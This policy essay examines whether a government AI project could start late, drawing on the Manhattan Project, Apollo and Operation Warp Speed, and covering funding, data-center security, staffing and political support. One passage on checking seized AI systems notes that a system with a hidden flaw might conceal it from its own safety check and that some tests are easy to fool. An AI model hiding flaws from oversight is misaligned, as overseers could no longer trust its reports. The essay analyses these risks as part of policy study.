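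Public alarm got Apollo approved quickly but did little to speed up the engineering. NASA took 14 months just to decide that it would reach the moon by sending a small lander down from a ship in lunar orbit. Spending peaked in fiscal year 1966, about five years after Kennedy's speech, and the landing came three years after that. In its peak year Apollo took 2.2 percent of federal spending, compared with 1 percent for the Manhattan Project. Eight years was fast enough because the opportunity to land on the moon wouldn't expire and the Soviet program had its own problems. A government AI project on that schedule would miss the six-month and two-year windows and barely fit within the ten-year one.

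### The vaccine

Operation Warp Speed is the best example of a late start that worked. When the Trump administration announced it on May 15, 2020, Covid-19 had already killed more than 80,000 Americans, and nobody had to argue that the danger was real. The first vaccine received authorization on December 11, less than seven months later.

The program was this quick because it began late in the vaccines' development. Scientists had worked on messenger-RNA vaccines for decades and on related coronaviruses for years. Moderna gave its vaccine to the first volunteers in March, two months before the program existed. The government added money and coordination. It backed several vaccines at once, paid companies to manufacture doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and helped the companies get supplies. It's hard to tell how much time this saved. Pfizer, whose vaccine came first, took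 no federal money for development, although it had a nearly $2 billion government order for 100 million doses. Production went less well than the science, falling far short of the program's goal of 300 million doses by January 2021.

Some people want to treat AI the same way. In the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025), the economist Sebastien Laye proposes that the government define the goal, set benchmarks, coordinate compute, protect the companies from spies, and fund a few ambitious projects in public laboratories and startups. He draws on a workshop that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy held with six professional forecasters and five policy experts. The participants considered AI systems that could make ten years of AI research progress in one year. They doubted that the government could manage such work directly, because the talent is specialized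 and scattered and the companies are entrenched, but they saw a clear need for its help with security.

Laye's model would probably be the quickest of the three to set up, because the companies, researchers and data centers already exist, much as the vaccine makers did. But Warp Speed gave the government vaccines without giving it control of the companies that made them. A country that wants faster AI could copy that arrangement, although the companies need little encouragement. A government that wants to decide how fast an intelligence explosion goes, or who gets the resulting systems, would need more than purchase orders. The terms that would give it real authority would likely take the longest to negotiate.

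The 2020 vaccine effort also had more room for delay, because a vaccine that arrives a year into a pandemic still saves a great many lives. A government AI project that is ready six months after superintelligence might be too late to direct anything.

### Private industry and the missing customer

All three programs relied on companies. DuPont built the reactors that made plutonium for the bomb, and contractors built nearly all of Apollo's hardware. So the use of private firms doesn't by itself make AI different.

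A government AI project today would differ from the Manhattan Project in ownership and demand. In 1942 there was no atomic industry, and the government created one, paid for it and was its only customer. *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer*, an opinion piece in Mint, treats this as the crucial fact, since Washington started and oversaw the whole enterprise and understood the science in it. A South China Morning Post article made a similar comparison about the Genesis Mission, a federal plan to combine the Energy Department's resources with those of technology companies, arguing that the United States had gone from owner in 1942 to "mere tenant". A government AI project would have to work around the companies' existing owners and customers, or override them.

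A government that starts late can take over or hire a working AI operation and skip the years the Manhattan Project spent building its factories. But it can't start as cheaply as the U.S. government did in 1940, when $6,000 helped keep the leading research going, because a serious stake in the frontier is already very expensive.

AI may resemble a fourth program, federal energy research, more than any of these. After the oil embargo of 1973, the United States spent heavily on new energy technology, and President Carter called the effort the "moral equivalent of war". By 2008 it had cost $118 billion in 2008 dollars, more than Apollo. The Congressional Research Service notes that people generally regard the 1970s investments as less successful than the bomb and the moon landing, and it gives two main reasons. The first is that energy research had several goals that sometimes conflicted, such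 as cheap fuel, varied supplies and a clean environment, while the other programs each had one. The second is that private buyers had to want the results. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which backed large plants that industry thought too risky, closed in 1986 after oil prices fell and it lost political support.

AI looks more like energy in both its goals and its customers. The commission that proposed an AGI program defined AGI with two different thresholds, and people want AI for medicine, profit, defense and much else. Most of the customers are private. A project with a narrower job, such as guarding model weights or supervising automated research, would have a clearer goal and the government as its customer. It would suit a crash program better than an effort to "win at AI", but it would also be much smaller than the projects usually proposed.

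### Is AI a weapon or an input?

Leopold Aschenbrenner used the Manhattan Project to predict that the government would take over AGI research. A critic can accept most of his claims about the power of AI and still deny that they imply a government takeover.

The argument starts from electricity, which is powerful, spread quickly and is essential to every modern army, yet never had a Manhattan Project. The same is true of steel, explosives, computing and the internet. Governments bought all of these, often as one customer among many, and still kept their military advantage because they could keep the last few steps secret and leave the rest of the industry open. A bomber needs electricity and jet engines, for example, but a rival who has both still can't build it without the blueprints and the right engineers. Taking over the whole supply chain would have been very expensive and added little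 protection.

On this view, nuclear weapons are the exception, because the state controls an unusually large share of the production chain and the product is already a weapon when it leaves the factory. An AI model may be more like electricity from a power station. Military use requires secret data, special tools and people who know how to use the model, all of which governments already know how to guard, so the model itself can stay commercial. If so, there is no single difficult step that a state could monopolize by seizing the laboratories, and a takeover is far from inevitable.

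AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* supports this with a different argument. A country either has nuclear weapons or it doesn't, and even one old bomb changes its position in the world, whereas the strategic value of AI comes in degrees. AI models are also software, which companies have a commercial reason to spread widely. Without an equivalent of the first bomb test, a government has no obvious endpoint to plan backward from.

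Training a frontier AI model is hard, and American export controls already treat the chips it requires as a bottleneck. But thieves can skip training by copying the model's weights, which they couldn't do with a power station. This gives the government a reason to guard the laboratories, and perhaps also the researchers who know how to train the next model with less compute.

The comparison with electricity also gets weaker as AI improves. Today's models may need people to supply the tools and context. A system that can do its own research could presumably build many of those tools, and turning the commercial product into a weapon would then take little extra work. So the critic's argument is strong when applied to an early start, when AI is still one input among many, but weaker when applied to a late one. Even if officials wanted a takeover more by then, it wouldn't necessarily succeed.

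Much depends on which abilities AI develops first. If AI could do many ordinary jobs for several years before it could do AI research, the economic effects would alarm governments while they still had time to get control of the largest stocks of chips. If the first system to alarm them is already good at AI research, the chips and methods may have spread too far to bring under control. Events at Anthropic in 2026 look more like the second case, because AI was speeding up research there while most office work still needed people.

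### Does the nuclear comparison mislead?

Gibbons, writing in War on the Rocks in September 2026, thinks the nuclear analogy has prevailed over at least fifty others and that its success is distorting policy. As an example of its official use, she cites Energy Secretary Chris Wright, who called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in 2025.

One of her objections is that the head of an AI company does not cause the harm as directly as a president who orders a nuclear launch. An American president can give that order alone, and it leads directly to the deaths. The head of an AI company also makes momentous decisions with few checks, but the damage comes after a product is released, when other people misuse it. She still accepts the analogy's point that it is dangerous to leave so much to single individuals. She wants to give the government space and time to deal with the many threats from advanced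 AI.

This is a good reason not to copy nuclear command arrangements, and it weakens the case for a project whose only purpose is to build the model first. A finished model could go to millions of users, whereas a bomb does nothing until someone orders its use, so control over building the model solves only part of the problem. The objection is weaker against using the Manhattan Project as a record of delays. How long a president takes to answer a letter, or an army to hire 125,000 people, doesn't depend on whether the product is a bomb. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of 43 scholarly works, similarly concludes, in general terms, that a historical case can inform policy even when the technologies differ a lot. If Gibbons is right that governments need to gain time, they might lose that time to delays like those in the three years between Einstein's letter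 and the Army's takeover.

The economic historian Adam Tooze raises a harder objection in *Against historic normalization* (2026). He argues that people who are uncertain turn to history and tend to find a story with an implied, comforting ending. In the story of the Manhattan Project, the United States notices the danger, spends the money and builds the bomb first. Anyone who uses that story to plan an AI project has already assumed a good deal about the outcome.

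### Failures and a moving target

The three programs are famous because they worked. Germany began official work on uranium in 1939, earlier than the United States, but its army gave up on a wartime bomb in 1942, so an early start did not guarantee success. The energy programs followed a public shock much like Apollo's and still lost direction. There must also be projects that some government considered, put off until the evidence was clearer and then never began, and hardly anyone counts these. Three successes and a couple of failures are too few to estimate the chance that a late start works. The cases can show that some delays are possible, and that a president with an agency already in place can act in six weeks.

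In all of these cases, the task also stayed the same while leaders decided. Uranium was no harder to enrich in 1942 than in 1939. The coronavirus mutated, but its mutation didn't keep speeding up. Automated AI research would make delay matter more. If progress runs at twice the old rate, companies advance as far during six months of deliberation as they once did in a year, and they may advance even further in the next six months. A government might recover some of that time by using the same AI systems to plan, hire and build. No earlier program had such tools, so none offers evidence on whether that would be enough.

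## Does the practical work of setting up a project get harder with time?

A government that puts off an AI project would probably find it harder to fund and much harder to secure. It might find the project easier to staff, because a company that automates its research depends less on researchers who can refuse to work for the state. A late project would also have more data centers to take over, but few of them would be secure enough to protect its secrets.

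### Money

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77 percent more than in 2025, Tom's Hardware reported after the companies' first-quarter results. A government project wouldn't have to match this, because much of it pays for data centers that also serve ordinary cloud customers. But the project would compete with these companies for the same chips, electricity and builders.

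The closest thing the United States has to a national AI project is the Genesis Mission, in which the Energy Department is building an AI platform to speed up scientific research. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that around 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to it by its first anniversary in November 2026. Companies had committed another $2.5 billion, partly in compute and access to models. At their planned rate, the four big companies spend as much as these commitments combined in about four days.

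Darío Gil, who directs the mission, told FedScoop that a lack of money was limiting its impact. The White House had asked for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office in fiscal year 2027, but both chambers of Congress rejected the request. A Senate draft in November included at most about $468 million for Genesis across three offices, roughly what the four companies spend in six hours.

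Genesis is meant to help scientists, so Congress might be more generous to a project meant to build frontier models. The Pentagon's request for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure in the same fiscal year is a better test. *Пентагон запрашивает средства на создание единой ИИ-инфраструктуры*, a report on the budget papers by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, breaks the sum into $29.5 billion for supercomputers and AI chips, $12.3 billion for data centers and $4.2 billion for related equipment. The plan includes highly secure data centers, according to Edwards (2026), in *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization*. The $46 billion would be a serious start on a government's own compute, but it is only about 6 percent of what the four companies planned to spend.

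Congress had not approved the request by late November. The administration had put it into a reconciliation bill, a type of budget bill that the Senate can pass with a simple majority. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that House appropriators called this approach to defense funding "risky and uncoordinated". Senator Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defense spending panel, then said Congress was out of time for reconciliation, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House*.

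The Energy Department was running on a stopgap law that held it to the previous year's funding until December 11. Agencies generally can't start new programs under a stopgap unless Congress grants them an exemption. The White House was already asking for exemptions in the next stopgap, according to Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*.

Presidents can issue orders much faster than Congress can fund them. *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey 2026) describes two directives issued within two weeks as among the most ambitious on AI in American history. But the Pentagon's $46 billion request was public by early May, and Congress had not decided on it more than six months later. If the window lasts six months, an ordinary budget dispute could use up all of it. Congress can move faster in an emergency, as it did during the pandemic,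 but a government can rely on that only if the emergency is obvious.

A government that wants to build its own frontier laboratory also needs more money with each year it waits, because a given budget shrinks relative to what the four companies spend. The Pentagon's $46 billion would have equaled about 11 percent of their capital spending in 2025, compared with 6 percent of their plans for 2026. A dollar spent later buys better chips, but the companies get the same improvement. Even a program on the scale of Apollo, which Chessen and Martell put at some $100 billion a year in today's economy, would spend only about a seventh as much as the four companies.

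### Taking over existing data centers

A government could move much faster by using existing data centers instead of building new ones. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, who reports spending a few years on the technical side of a frontier company, estimates that new chip orders take months or years to fill, while existing capacity could change hands within weeks. The organization that receives the chips would still need to know how to use them. In terms of available capacity, waiting helps, because the companies build more data centers every month at their own expense.

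The government would still have to pay for what it took, because the US Constitution requires "just compensation" when the state takes private property. That property has become very expensive. OpenAI and Anthropic each filed to sell shares to the public in June 2026, amid talk of trillion-dollar valuations, according to Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026). Buying both at a trillion dollars each would cost more than the $1.45 trillion defense budget the administration sought for fiscal 2027.

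Buying an AI company might not include the data centers it uses. AI companies get much of their compute through long-term contracts with cloud companies, so a government that bought Anthropic would take on the payments for those contracts as well as any chips the company owns. The government could instead rent the compute, or use its powers to put its own orders first. Both options cost far less than buying a company, but they give the government less control, since the company would still own the models and employ the people who build them.

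The Schneier on Security essay calls for a government takeover if investors turn against the AI companies. A government that waited for a crash would presumably pay much less, but it can't plan on one, and an intelligence explosion would more likely push the price up.

The government might also bring the price down by threatening to take over, but the threat could backfire. In a scenario jhallard invented about Anthropic, investors value the company less because the state might seize its work. The company then struggles to raise money for compute it has already promised to buy, in contracts worth up to tens of billions of dollars. The government has to guarantee those contracts to prevent a wider crash, and it demands board seats in return. By then many staff and customers have left, and the government controls a company that is no longer at the frontier.

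This thought experiment assumes that the government targets one company while its rivals continue to operate freely. If the government took control of all the leading laboratories on the same terms, staff and customers would have fewer places to go. But this would cost more, and more things could go wrong at once.

### Can security wait?

Delay does the most damage to security, according to Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that works on AI and national security. For *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), they spent 12 months studying how the United States could set up a national project and how it might fail. They interviewed more than 100 people, including researchers and executives at leading AI companies, former special forces operators, intelligence professionals, data center builders and constitutional lawyers. In November 2024 they visited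 a large AI data center with former special forces and intelligence people, who looked for ways to attack it.

The visitors quickly found weaknesses. One said that a strike costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component of the data center, which had cost about $2 billion. The site's head of security said repairs would take at least six months, and perhaps a year. Many critical parts had order backlogs of years, so an attacker could keep the site closed for a long time without destroying much of it.

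The supply chain worried Harris and Harris more. Most transformer substations contain Chinese-made parts that could serve as back doors for sabotage. Another weak point is a small chip that monitors a server's temperature and power and keeps running when the server is off. Whoever controls this chip has deep access to the machine, and one Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes about 70 percent of the world's supply. Harris and Harris conclude that moving production of such parts to the United States or its allies would take years, so they think it would be too late to start after politicians have agreed that a project needs protection.

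They conclude that security "can't be bolted on later". They want a new data center designed for security from the start, and in April 2025 they thought the government might have to break ground on a gigawatt-scale site within months.

Some of their evidence suggests that a government could add some protection late. Simple, inexpensive additions to the building could stop the cheapest attack they found, and they also recommend paying for experiments in retrofitting existing data centers. But a government couldn't quickly set up a trustworthy source of transformers and monitoring chips. A former intelligence official told them that the only guaranteed defense is to control every step from the mine to the finished machine. Starting early probably wouldn't achieve that either, and they accept that perfect security is impossible. They aim instead to make attacks traceable, so that the attacker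 has to fear retaliation.

Much of this is hard to check because the sources are mostly anonymous and the published version blacks out the details of the attacks. People who spend their careers planning sabotage may also overrate how often anyone will try it, and Harris and Harris argue for urgent action throughout. But one forecast they report has held up fairly well. Insiders told them in early 2025 that AI wrote up to half of their company's code and would write 75 percent by the end of the year. Anthropic reported 80 percent in June 2026.

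### How secure is secure enough?

A report by researchers at RAND, a policy research organization, gives the usual scale for protecting model weights, with five security levels (SL1 to SL5). AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) explains that SL1 stops amateur hackers and untargeted attacks, and that each higher level assumes a more focused attacker with more resources. SL5 has to withstand the world's best espionage organizations when they make the theft a top priority. Such an organization might have more than 1,000 people and could spend years breaking into networks, recruiting employees, tampering with hardware and measuring a building's power use for clues about the models inside.

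To reach SL5, a project would have to keep the weights on a completely isolated network, inspect devices thoroughly and often, and prove mathematically that key hardware does what its designers intended. A former Israeli cyber operative told Harris and Harris that this would be "really hard".

Sella Nevo, the lead author of the RAND report, thinks people exaggerate how much SL5 would affect staff. Most researchers don't need to read the full frontier model's weights, so the strictest rules would apply only to the small groups who do. He also told AI Frontiers that a project would need SL5 only if a highly capable rival like China would make stealing from it a top priority. China would presumably do so for any project that tried to build superintelligence first.

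Selling a model makes it harder to protect. Nevo said there was no reliable way to ensure that nobody could use an AI system on the internet to extract sensitive information, including its weights. A competitor can also train a smaller model to copy a larger one's outputs, which is called distillation. OpenAI suggested that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done this with an OpenAI model. A government that took over a company late would inherit systems that millions of people had already been able to query.

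### Why stolen secrets stay stolen

The theft of model weights is harder to detect and reverse than the theft of a supercomputer, because a thief can copy the file and leave the original in place. The company may not notice, and even if it does, nobody can prove that every copy has been destroyed. Research methods are harder still to recover, because a rival's engineers can't unlearn them. Security added later can protect new models, but it can't undo the theft of earlier ones.

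Harris and Harris believe that much has already been stolen. They say that China has "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American AI companies, and that insiders told them foreign states were regularly stealing leading models' weights. The public cases they list include a former Google engineer who took AI trade secrets to Chinese firms, and phishing attacks on OpenAI employees, but no confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights. Their claim could be right, since successful espionage often stays secret, but the published evidence doesn't establish it.

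Stolen models also lose value quickly. jhallard estimates that a frontier model falls behind the best private alternatives within about three months. A copy stolen in 2024 is therefore of little use in 2026. If nothing else changed, a government could start late, secure the next few models and wait for the stolen ones to become obsolete.

Automated research would change this, because a stolen model that can do AI research can help build its own successor. The thief would still need plenty of chips, but would no longer need to steal again every few months. The most important thefts would then happen in the last months before a late project starts, when the models are becoming good researchers and the companies still guard them with private security. In a scenario that Harris and Harris describe, an American company gets close to superintelligence, Chinese spies copy what they need, saboteurs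 slow the company down, and China's own companies finish the work.

### The staff can leave

jhallard thinks a forced takeover would fail today mainly because a government can seize a data center but can't make researchers have good ideas. There is no fixed recipe for building frontier models. Researchers make many of the important decisions under time pressure, partly by intuition, and a good deal of what they know isn't written down. Meta hired leading researchers from its rivals with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars and still hadn't caught up by early 2026. If Meta couldn't buy a working team with that much money, a government that took one over by force would have little reason to expect its members to keep working as before.

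The most important researchers are also the hardest to pressure. Many are already rich, many chose their employer for its mission, and California law lets them move to a competitor at will. They can also slow the work without resigning. In the scenario about Anthropic, people stop working late, write more memos to protect themselves, and take twice as long to finish what the government has ordered. Then three or four senior people leave in a month, and their replacements have to learn systems that only those people understood.

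Security checks make the problem worse. A standard government background check can take months or even years, and by one measure that AI Frontiers cites, nearly half of top-tier AI researchers are originally from China. The government might be unable to clear many of them. Nevo's point helps, because if only a small group can read the weights, only that group needs the strictest checks. But that group is likely to include some of the people the project needs most.

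On June 12, 2026, the government showed how quickly it could disrupt a company's staff. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees in the United States, from using Fable, Anthropic's newest public model, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. Researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around the model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in Mowshowitz's *American Government Takes Down Claude*, the order arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, gave no specific details of the security concern, and also covered Mythos 5, a version for selected organizations. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were American, so it shut both models down for everyone.

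Dean Ball, an AI policy researcher, pointed out that Anthropic's foreign employees would lose access too. He thought this might make the order the first regulation of self-improving AI, by accident. The government lifted the restrictions about three weeks later (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable model is back*). Officials had used a letter to stop a frontier model within hours, but they had not tried to run the company, and nothing about the episode suggests that they could have.

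### Would automated researchers remove the problem?

Tyler Cowen, an economist who sits on an advisory board at Anthropic, has doubted for some time that a government could do this work. In March 2026 he opposed nationalization mainly on the grounds of organizational capacity, according to *How to Lose the AI Arms Race* (2026) on TBPN Digest, a site that summarizes other people's work. After the Fable order, he warned in *A Dangerous Turn in AI* that this kind of move could cripple AI progress in the United States and elsewhere.

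That June, Cowen also listed limits on the government's power over the laboratories, and the AI commentator Andrew Curran replied that automated researchers would remove the need for the staff. If AI systems do the research, a researcher who threatens to resign has no leverage. The state could take the chips and the weights and use the systems to continue the research.

jhallard had reached a similar conclusion earlier in the year, and credits Herbie Bradley with the idea. A company that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers breaks under pressure. A company with 15 executives in charge of automated research looks more like a defense contractor, and the government has managed those for decades. It can replace executives, investigate them or put its own people on the board. So the government might do best to wait patiently until the companies have automated away the people who could resist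 it.

The best practical argument for a late start is that each task AI automates makes the company less dependent on the person who used to do it. Dependence on staff probably does fall over time, but a government takeover would still need people for at least two jobs, directing the research and checking it.

Someone has to decide what the automated researchers should work on. METR found that people still did this at Anthropic at the end of 2026. Officials could set broad goals, such as a stronger defense against cyberattacks, but they would struggle to turn those goals into research plans, choose between expensive experiments, or tell whether a surprising result was a discovery or a mistake. An AI system might do all of this for them, but then they would be approving plans they didn't understand.

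Checking the AI systems is harder. A government that takes over an automated laboratory needs to know whether the systems follow instructions and whether their safety tests are reliable. The people who built the systems know where earlier versions failed and which tests are easy to fool. If they leave, the government could ask the AI to check itself, but a system with a hidden flaw might also hide it from the check. The government could instead use a rival company's model, which would help if the two models didn't share the same flaw. It could also bring in outside experts, but METR needed eleven weeks just to estimate Anthropic's pace, even with the company's help. A team that arrived after a hostile takeover wouldn't have that much time or the company's help.

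The automated researchers might also refuse. In jhallard's scenario, the government gets the company's latest model, but it declines some military and surveillance requests because of how the company trained it. Removing those refusals means retraining the model, and the people who know how to do that are the ones who object. If the government used AI systems instead, they might decline to help for the same reason the model declined those requests.

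jhallard admits that the number of people who matter may not fall to zero. The last 50 in the building could be the ones whose judgment no system can copy, and each would then have more bargaining power than before. A government might find it easier to win over 50 people than several hundred, since it could offer each of them far more money or influence. But 50 people who know and trust one another could also agree to walk out together.

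Timing also limits the argument, because the government can do without the staff only once automation is nearly complete, and most of the window may have passed by then. Suppose, as an invented example, that the window is 24 months long and a company can manage without most of its researchers after 15. If the takeover then takes nine months, waiting will have solved the staffing problem, but the project will start work only when superintelligence arrives.

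Automation makes it easier for a government to seize a laboratory and keep it running, but does less to help the government understand what it has seized. Researchers' ability to quit also limits what a government can do with the project, which is a reason some people wouldn't want them to lose it.

### What happens during set-up

Suppose, as an illustration, that setting up the project takes 9 months and that AI research runs at *m* times its old pace throughout. By the time the project begins, the companies will have made as much progress as they would have made in 9*m* months at the old pace.

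| Pace of research (*m*) | Progress during a 9-month set-up |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | about 11 months' worth |
| 2 | 18 months' worth |
| 5 | 45 months' worth |

If AI progress ran at 1.2 times the old pace for nine months, officials who had planned around the best model at the start would find it out of date by about one year of progress at the old pace. At five times the old pace, it would be nearly four years out of date, and the plans for security, staff and testing might be useless. If the pace rose steadily from two to five times the old pace over the nine months, it would average 3.5 times, and the companies would make about 32 months' worth of progress.

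If AI research moved at five times its old pace, the government would have to finish in a little over two months instead of nine to fall no further behind than it would have at 1.2 times. With AI's help, it could draft contracts and design buildings in that time. AI could do less to speed up a background check that depends on interviews with an applicant's neighbors, or the delivery of a transformer with a long waiting list.

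How much this matters depends on the time between the first clear signs and superintelligence. The next table assumes that the government takes six months to decide after those signs, and shows how much working time is left after set-up before superintelligence arrives. The three set-up times are guesses: three months for contracts with companies that stay in their present buildings, nine months for taking over and reorganizing a company, and 36 months for a new, highly secure data center.

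| Set-up | Six-month window | Two-year window | Ten-year window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts, 3 months | 3 months too late | 15 months left | 111 months left |
| Takeover, 9 months | 9 months too late | 9 months left | 105 months left |
| New secure site, 36 months | 36 months too late | 18 months too late | 78 months left |

In a ten-year window, any of these projects would work, and the government would have time to try one and change its mind. None would work in a six-month window. The choice of project matters most in a two-year window. Contracts would leave more than a year for work, but the new site would open a year and a half after it was needed. To have the site ready just as superintelligence arrived, the government would have had to decide a year before the first signs. If METR's assessment in November 2026 was the first sign, that deadline passed in November 2025, seven months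 after Gladstone published its warning.

A government could combine these options by signing contracts at once and moving the most sensitive work to a secure site when it opens. But the project would spend its first three years in buildings that Gladstone's visitors thought they could disable for the price of a car. Its early work would be exposed when thieves wanted it most, though that may still be better than waiting for the new site.

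The other way to gain time is to stop the companies during set-up. If they pause, *m* falls toward zero and the project can catch up, at least with American companies. The Fable order suggests that officials could stop the sale of a model almost overnight, with very little money or staff. Stopping research is harder, because officials would have to know which experiments a company was running and whether they had really ended. At the end of 2026, officials had few ways of finding out.

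## Does political support grow as the stakes become visible?

Political support for controlling frontier AI grew a great deal in 2026, but support for a government project to build it grew very little. By December, most voters expected AI to do more harm than good, Democrats who had just won Congress were promising subpoenas, and the heads of the largest AI companies were asking for binding limits. The federal government still hadn't taken charge of any laboratory. If a government waits for public alarm to build support for a project, the alarm may mostly increase support for other measures.

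### The forecast that Washington would wake up

The best-known forecast that support will come is in *IV. The Project*, part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected the mood in Washington to turn somber around 2026 or 2027, and some form of government AGI project to exist by 2027 or 2028. In his forecast, a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, the leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. He didn't think this required formal nationalization, since the companies might work with the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do.

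Aschenbrenner compared the change of mood he expected to the spring of 2020. In late February he was buying masks and betting against the stock market, while the mayor of New York was encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10 percent of GDP. He concluded that governments can't act on an exponential trend while its effects are far off, but act on an enormous scale once the threat is close. With AI, he expected the threat to feel close once scientists, executives and officials agreed that superintelligence was near and something had frightened them. A model might hack critical systems by itself or help novices make bioweapons, or Americans might learn that Chinese spies had infiltrated the laboratories.

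Aschenbrenner didn't want the government to wait for this. He wrote that "earlier seems better", because officials would need a couple of years to secure the laboratories, learn the subject and make a merged organization work. He also expected them to act very late, as they did with Covid and the atomic bomb. But in his timetable the project begins about a year before the intelligence explosion, which he dated to 2028 or 2029, so it would narrowly count as an early start.

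Aschenbrenner thinks federal officials would obviously step in if a company developed superintelligence tomorrow, and it's hard to disagree. The weak step in his argument is treating a government project as the only plausible response, since officials could instead inspect the company, shut it down or buy its products. The events of 2026 are a fair test of that assumption.

### What leaders would have to believe

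Will MacAskill connects support more closely to what leaders believe. In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* (January 2026), he considers a project that several democracies would sponsor and oversee, with the United States as the largest partner. US political leaders might think AI will matter about as much as electricity, flight or the internet, or they might think an intelligence explosion is a real possibility. In such an explosion, algorithms could become 100,000 times as efficient within a year, or the economy could begin to double every year.

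MacAskill thinks a joint project is more likely if leaders take an intelligence explosion seriously. The United States would give up much more because it would have much more to gain. Other countries would also bargain harder, since they might lose all their power if left out. For example, the countries that make essential chip equipment could threaten to stop supplying American companies, or to supply China instead. Such threats sound far-fetched while everyone expects AI to be about as important as the internet. But MacAskill thinks leaders are more likely to hold that view, or something close to it.

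The chance of a government-led project could depend heavily on whether leaders come to expect an intelligence explosion. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that there is a 30 percent chance they do, and that the chance of a project is 20 percent if they do and 2 percent if they don't. The overall chance is (0.3 × 0.2) + (0.7 × 0.02), or 7.4 percent, and most of it comes from the case where they do. If the chance of leaders expecting an explosion doubles to 60 percent, the chance of a project rises to 12.8 percent. That is still small, because many leaders who expect an intelligence explosion would respond in some other way.

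MacAskill suggests making political leaders more aware that an explosion could come soon. He has become more hesitant about the project itself, partly because he now thinks a fairly muted software explosion is more likely than he did before, and partly because companies may have commercial reasons to work out how to make AI do what people intend. Ten months later, METR published an estimate that Anthropic had doubled its pace. This is some evidence that an explosion is possible, although a doubling that went no further would be quite muted.

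### Why alarm might not turn into support

AI companies become richer and more important to the economy as AI improves, so a takeover gets more dangerous for a president. Futurism cites a St. Louis Fed analysis in which AI-related spending accounted for about 38 percent of real US growth in the first nine months of 2025. Not every economist accepts that calculation, but even if the true share was half as large, a president who frightened AI investors could cause a recession.

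Other issues also compete with AI for political attention. In October, as President Trump set up a task force on AI, the US military was weighing further strikes on Iran, according to Hindustan Times. A president can follow more than one crisis, but Congress has a limited number of weeks to pass laws, and a national project would take many of them.

Partisanship could also limit support. If one party makes AI its issue, the other has a reason to oppose its proposals. A national project would be especially vulnerable because its supporters would have to trust the sitting president with it. Someone might favor public control of AI in principle but refuse to give that control to Donald Trump or his successor.

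Finally, companies test their best models internally for months and may never release the most alarming ones. Voters and most officials would then judge AI by older models. This is the most serious problem for Aschenbrenner's comparison with Covid, since nobody could keep full hospitals secret. But employees talk, and a dangerous system may do damage outside the company.

### What people mean by government control

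A frightened public could want at least four different things, and news stories often treat them as one.

| Demand | What the government would do | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Test models, audit companies and require reports of accidents | Legal access and inspectors who understand the work |
| A halt | Stop companies from training or releasing some models | Authority to give the order and a way to check that they obey |
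| Ownership | Hold shares in the companies, or all of them | Money or a new tax, and voting rights if it wants a say |
| A development project | Choose the research goals and direct the work | Staff, compute, secure buildings and a large budget |

One of these powers can lead to another. For example, inspectors learn how a laboratory works, and their successors could use that knowledge to run one. But someone who wants companies to stop building superintelligence has no obvious reason to want the government to build it instead.

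### The Pentagon threatens Anthropic

In February, the government came the closest it has to forcing a company to change a model. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, but didn't want the military to use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Copp and Duncan reported in the Washington Post article *Hegseth threatens to force AI firm to share tech, escalating Anthropic standoff* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, until 5:01 p.m. on a Friday to accept the military's terms. Hegseth threatened to cancel the contract, label Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain, or invoke the Defense Production Act if Amodei refused.

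President Truman signed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. It lets a president require companies to fill defense orders before others, and it lets the government offer loans to expand production. According to the Associated Press' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026), presidents have used it for Covid supplies, baby formula and hurricane relief. President Biden used it in 2023 to require AI developers to share safety test results, in an order that Trump later repealed.

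Using the Defense Production Act on Anthropic could have meant forcing the company to adapt its model to the Pentagon's needs without the built-in limits. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, told the Associated Press that no government had ever used the act to make a company produce something it considered unsafe, or to dictate its terms of service. If the courts had allowed it, the Pentagon would have gained some control over how a company trains its models, which is part of leading development, but it still wouldn't have chosen Anthropic's research goals.

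In September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's decision to blacklist Anthropic from military contracts (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The government more often applies the label it gave Anthropic, "supply-chain risk", to companies it suspects of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, 2026). The ruling confirmed that the government could punish a frontier company for refusing its terms. But a blacklist pushes the company away from the state, while a government that wanted to lead frontier development would try to bring Anthropic's researchers closer.

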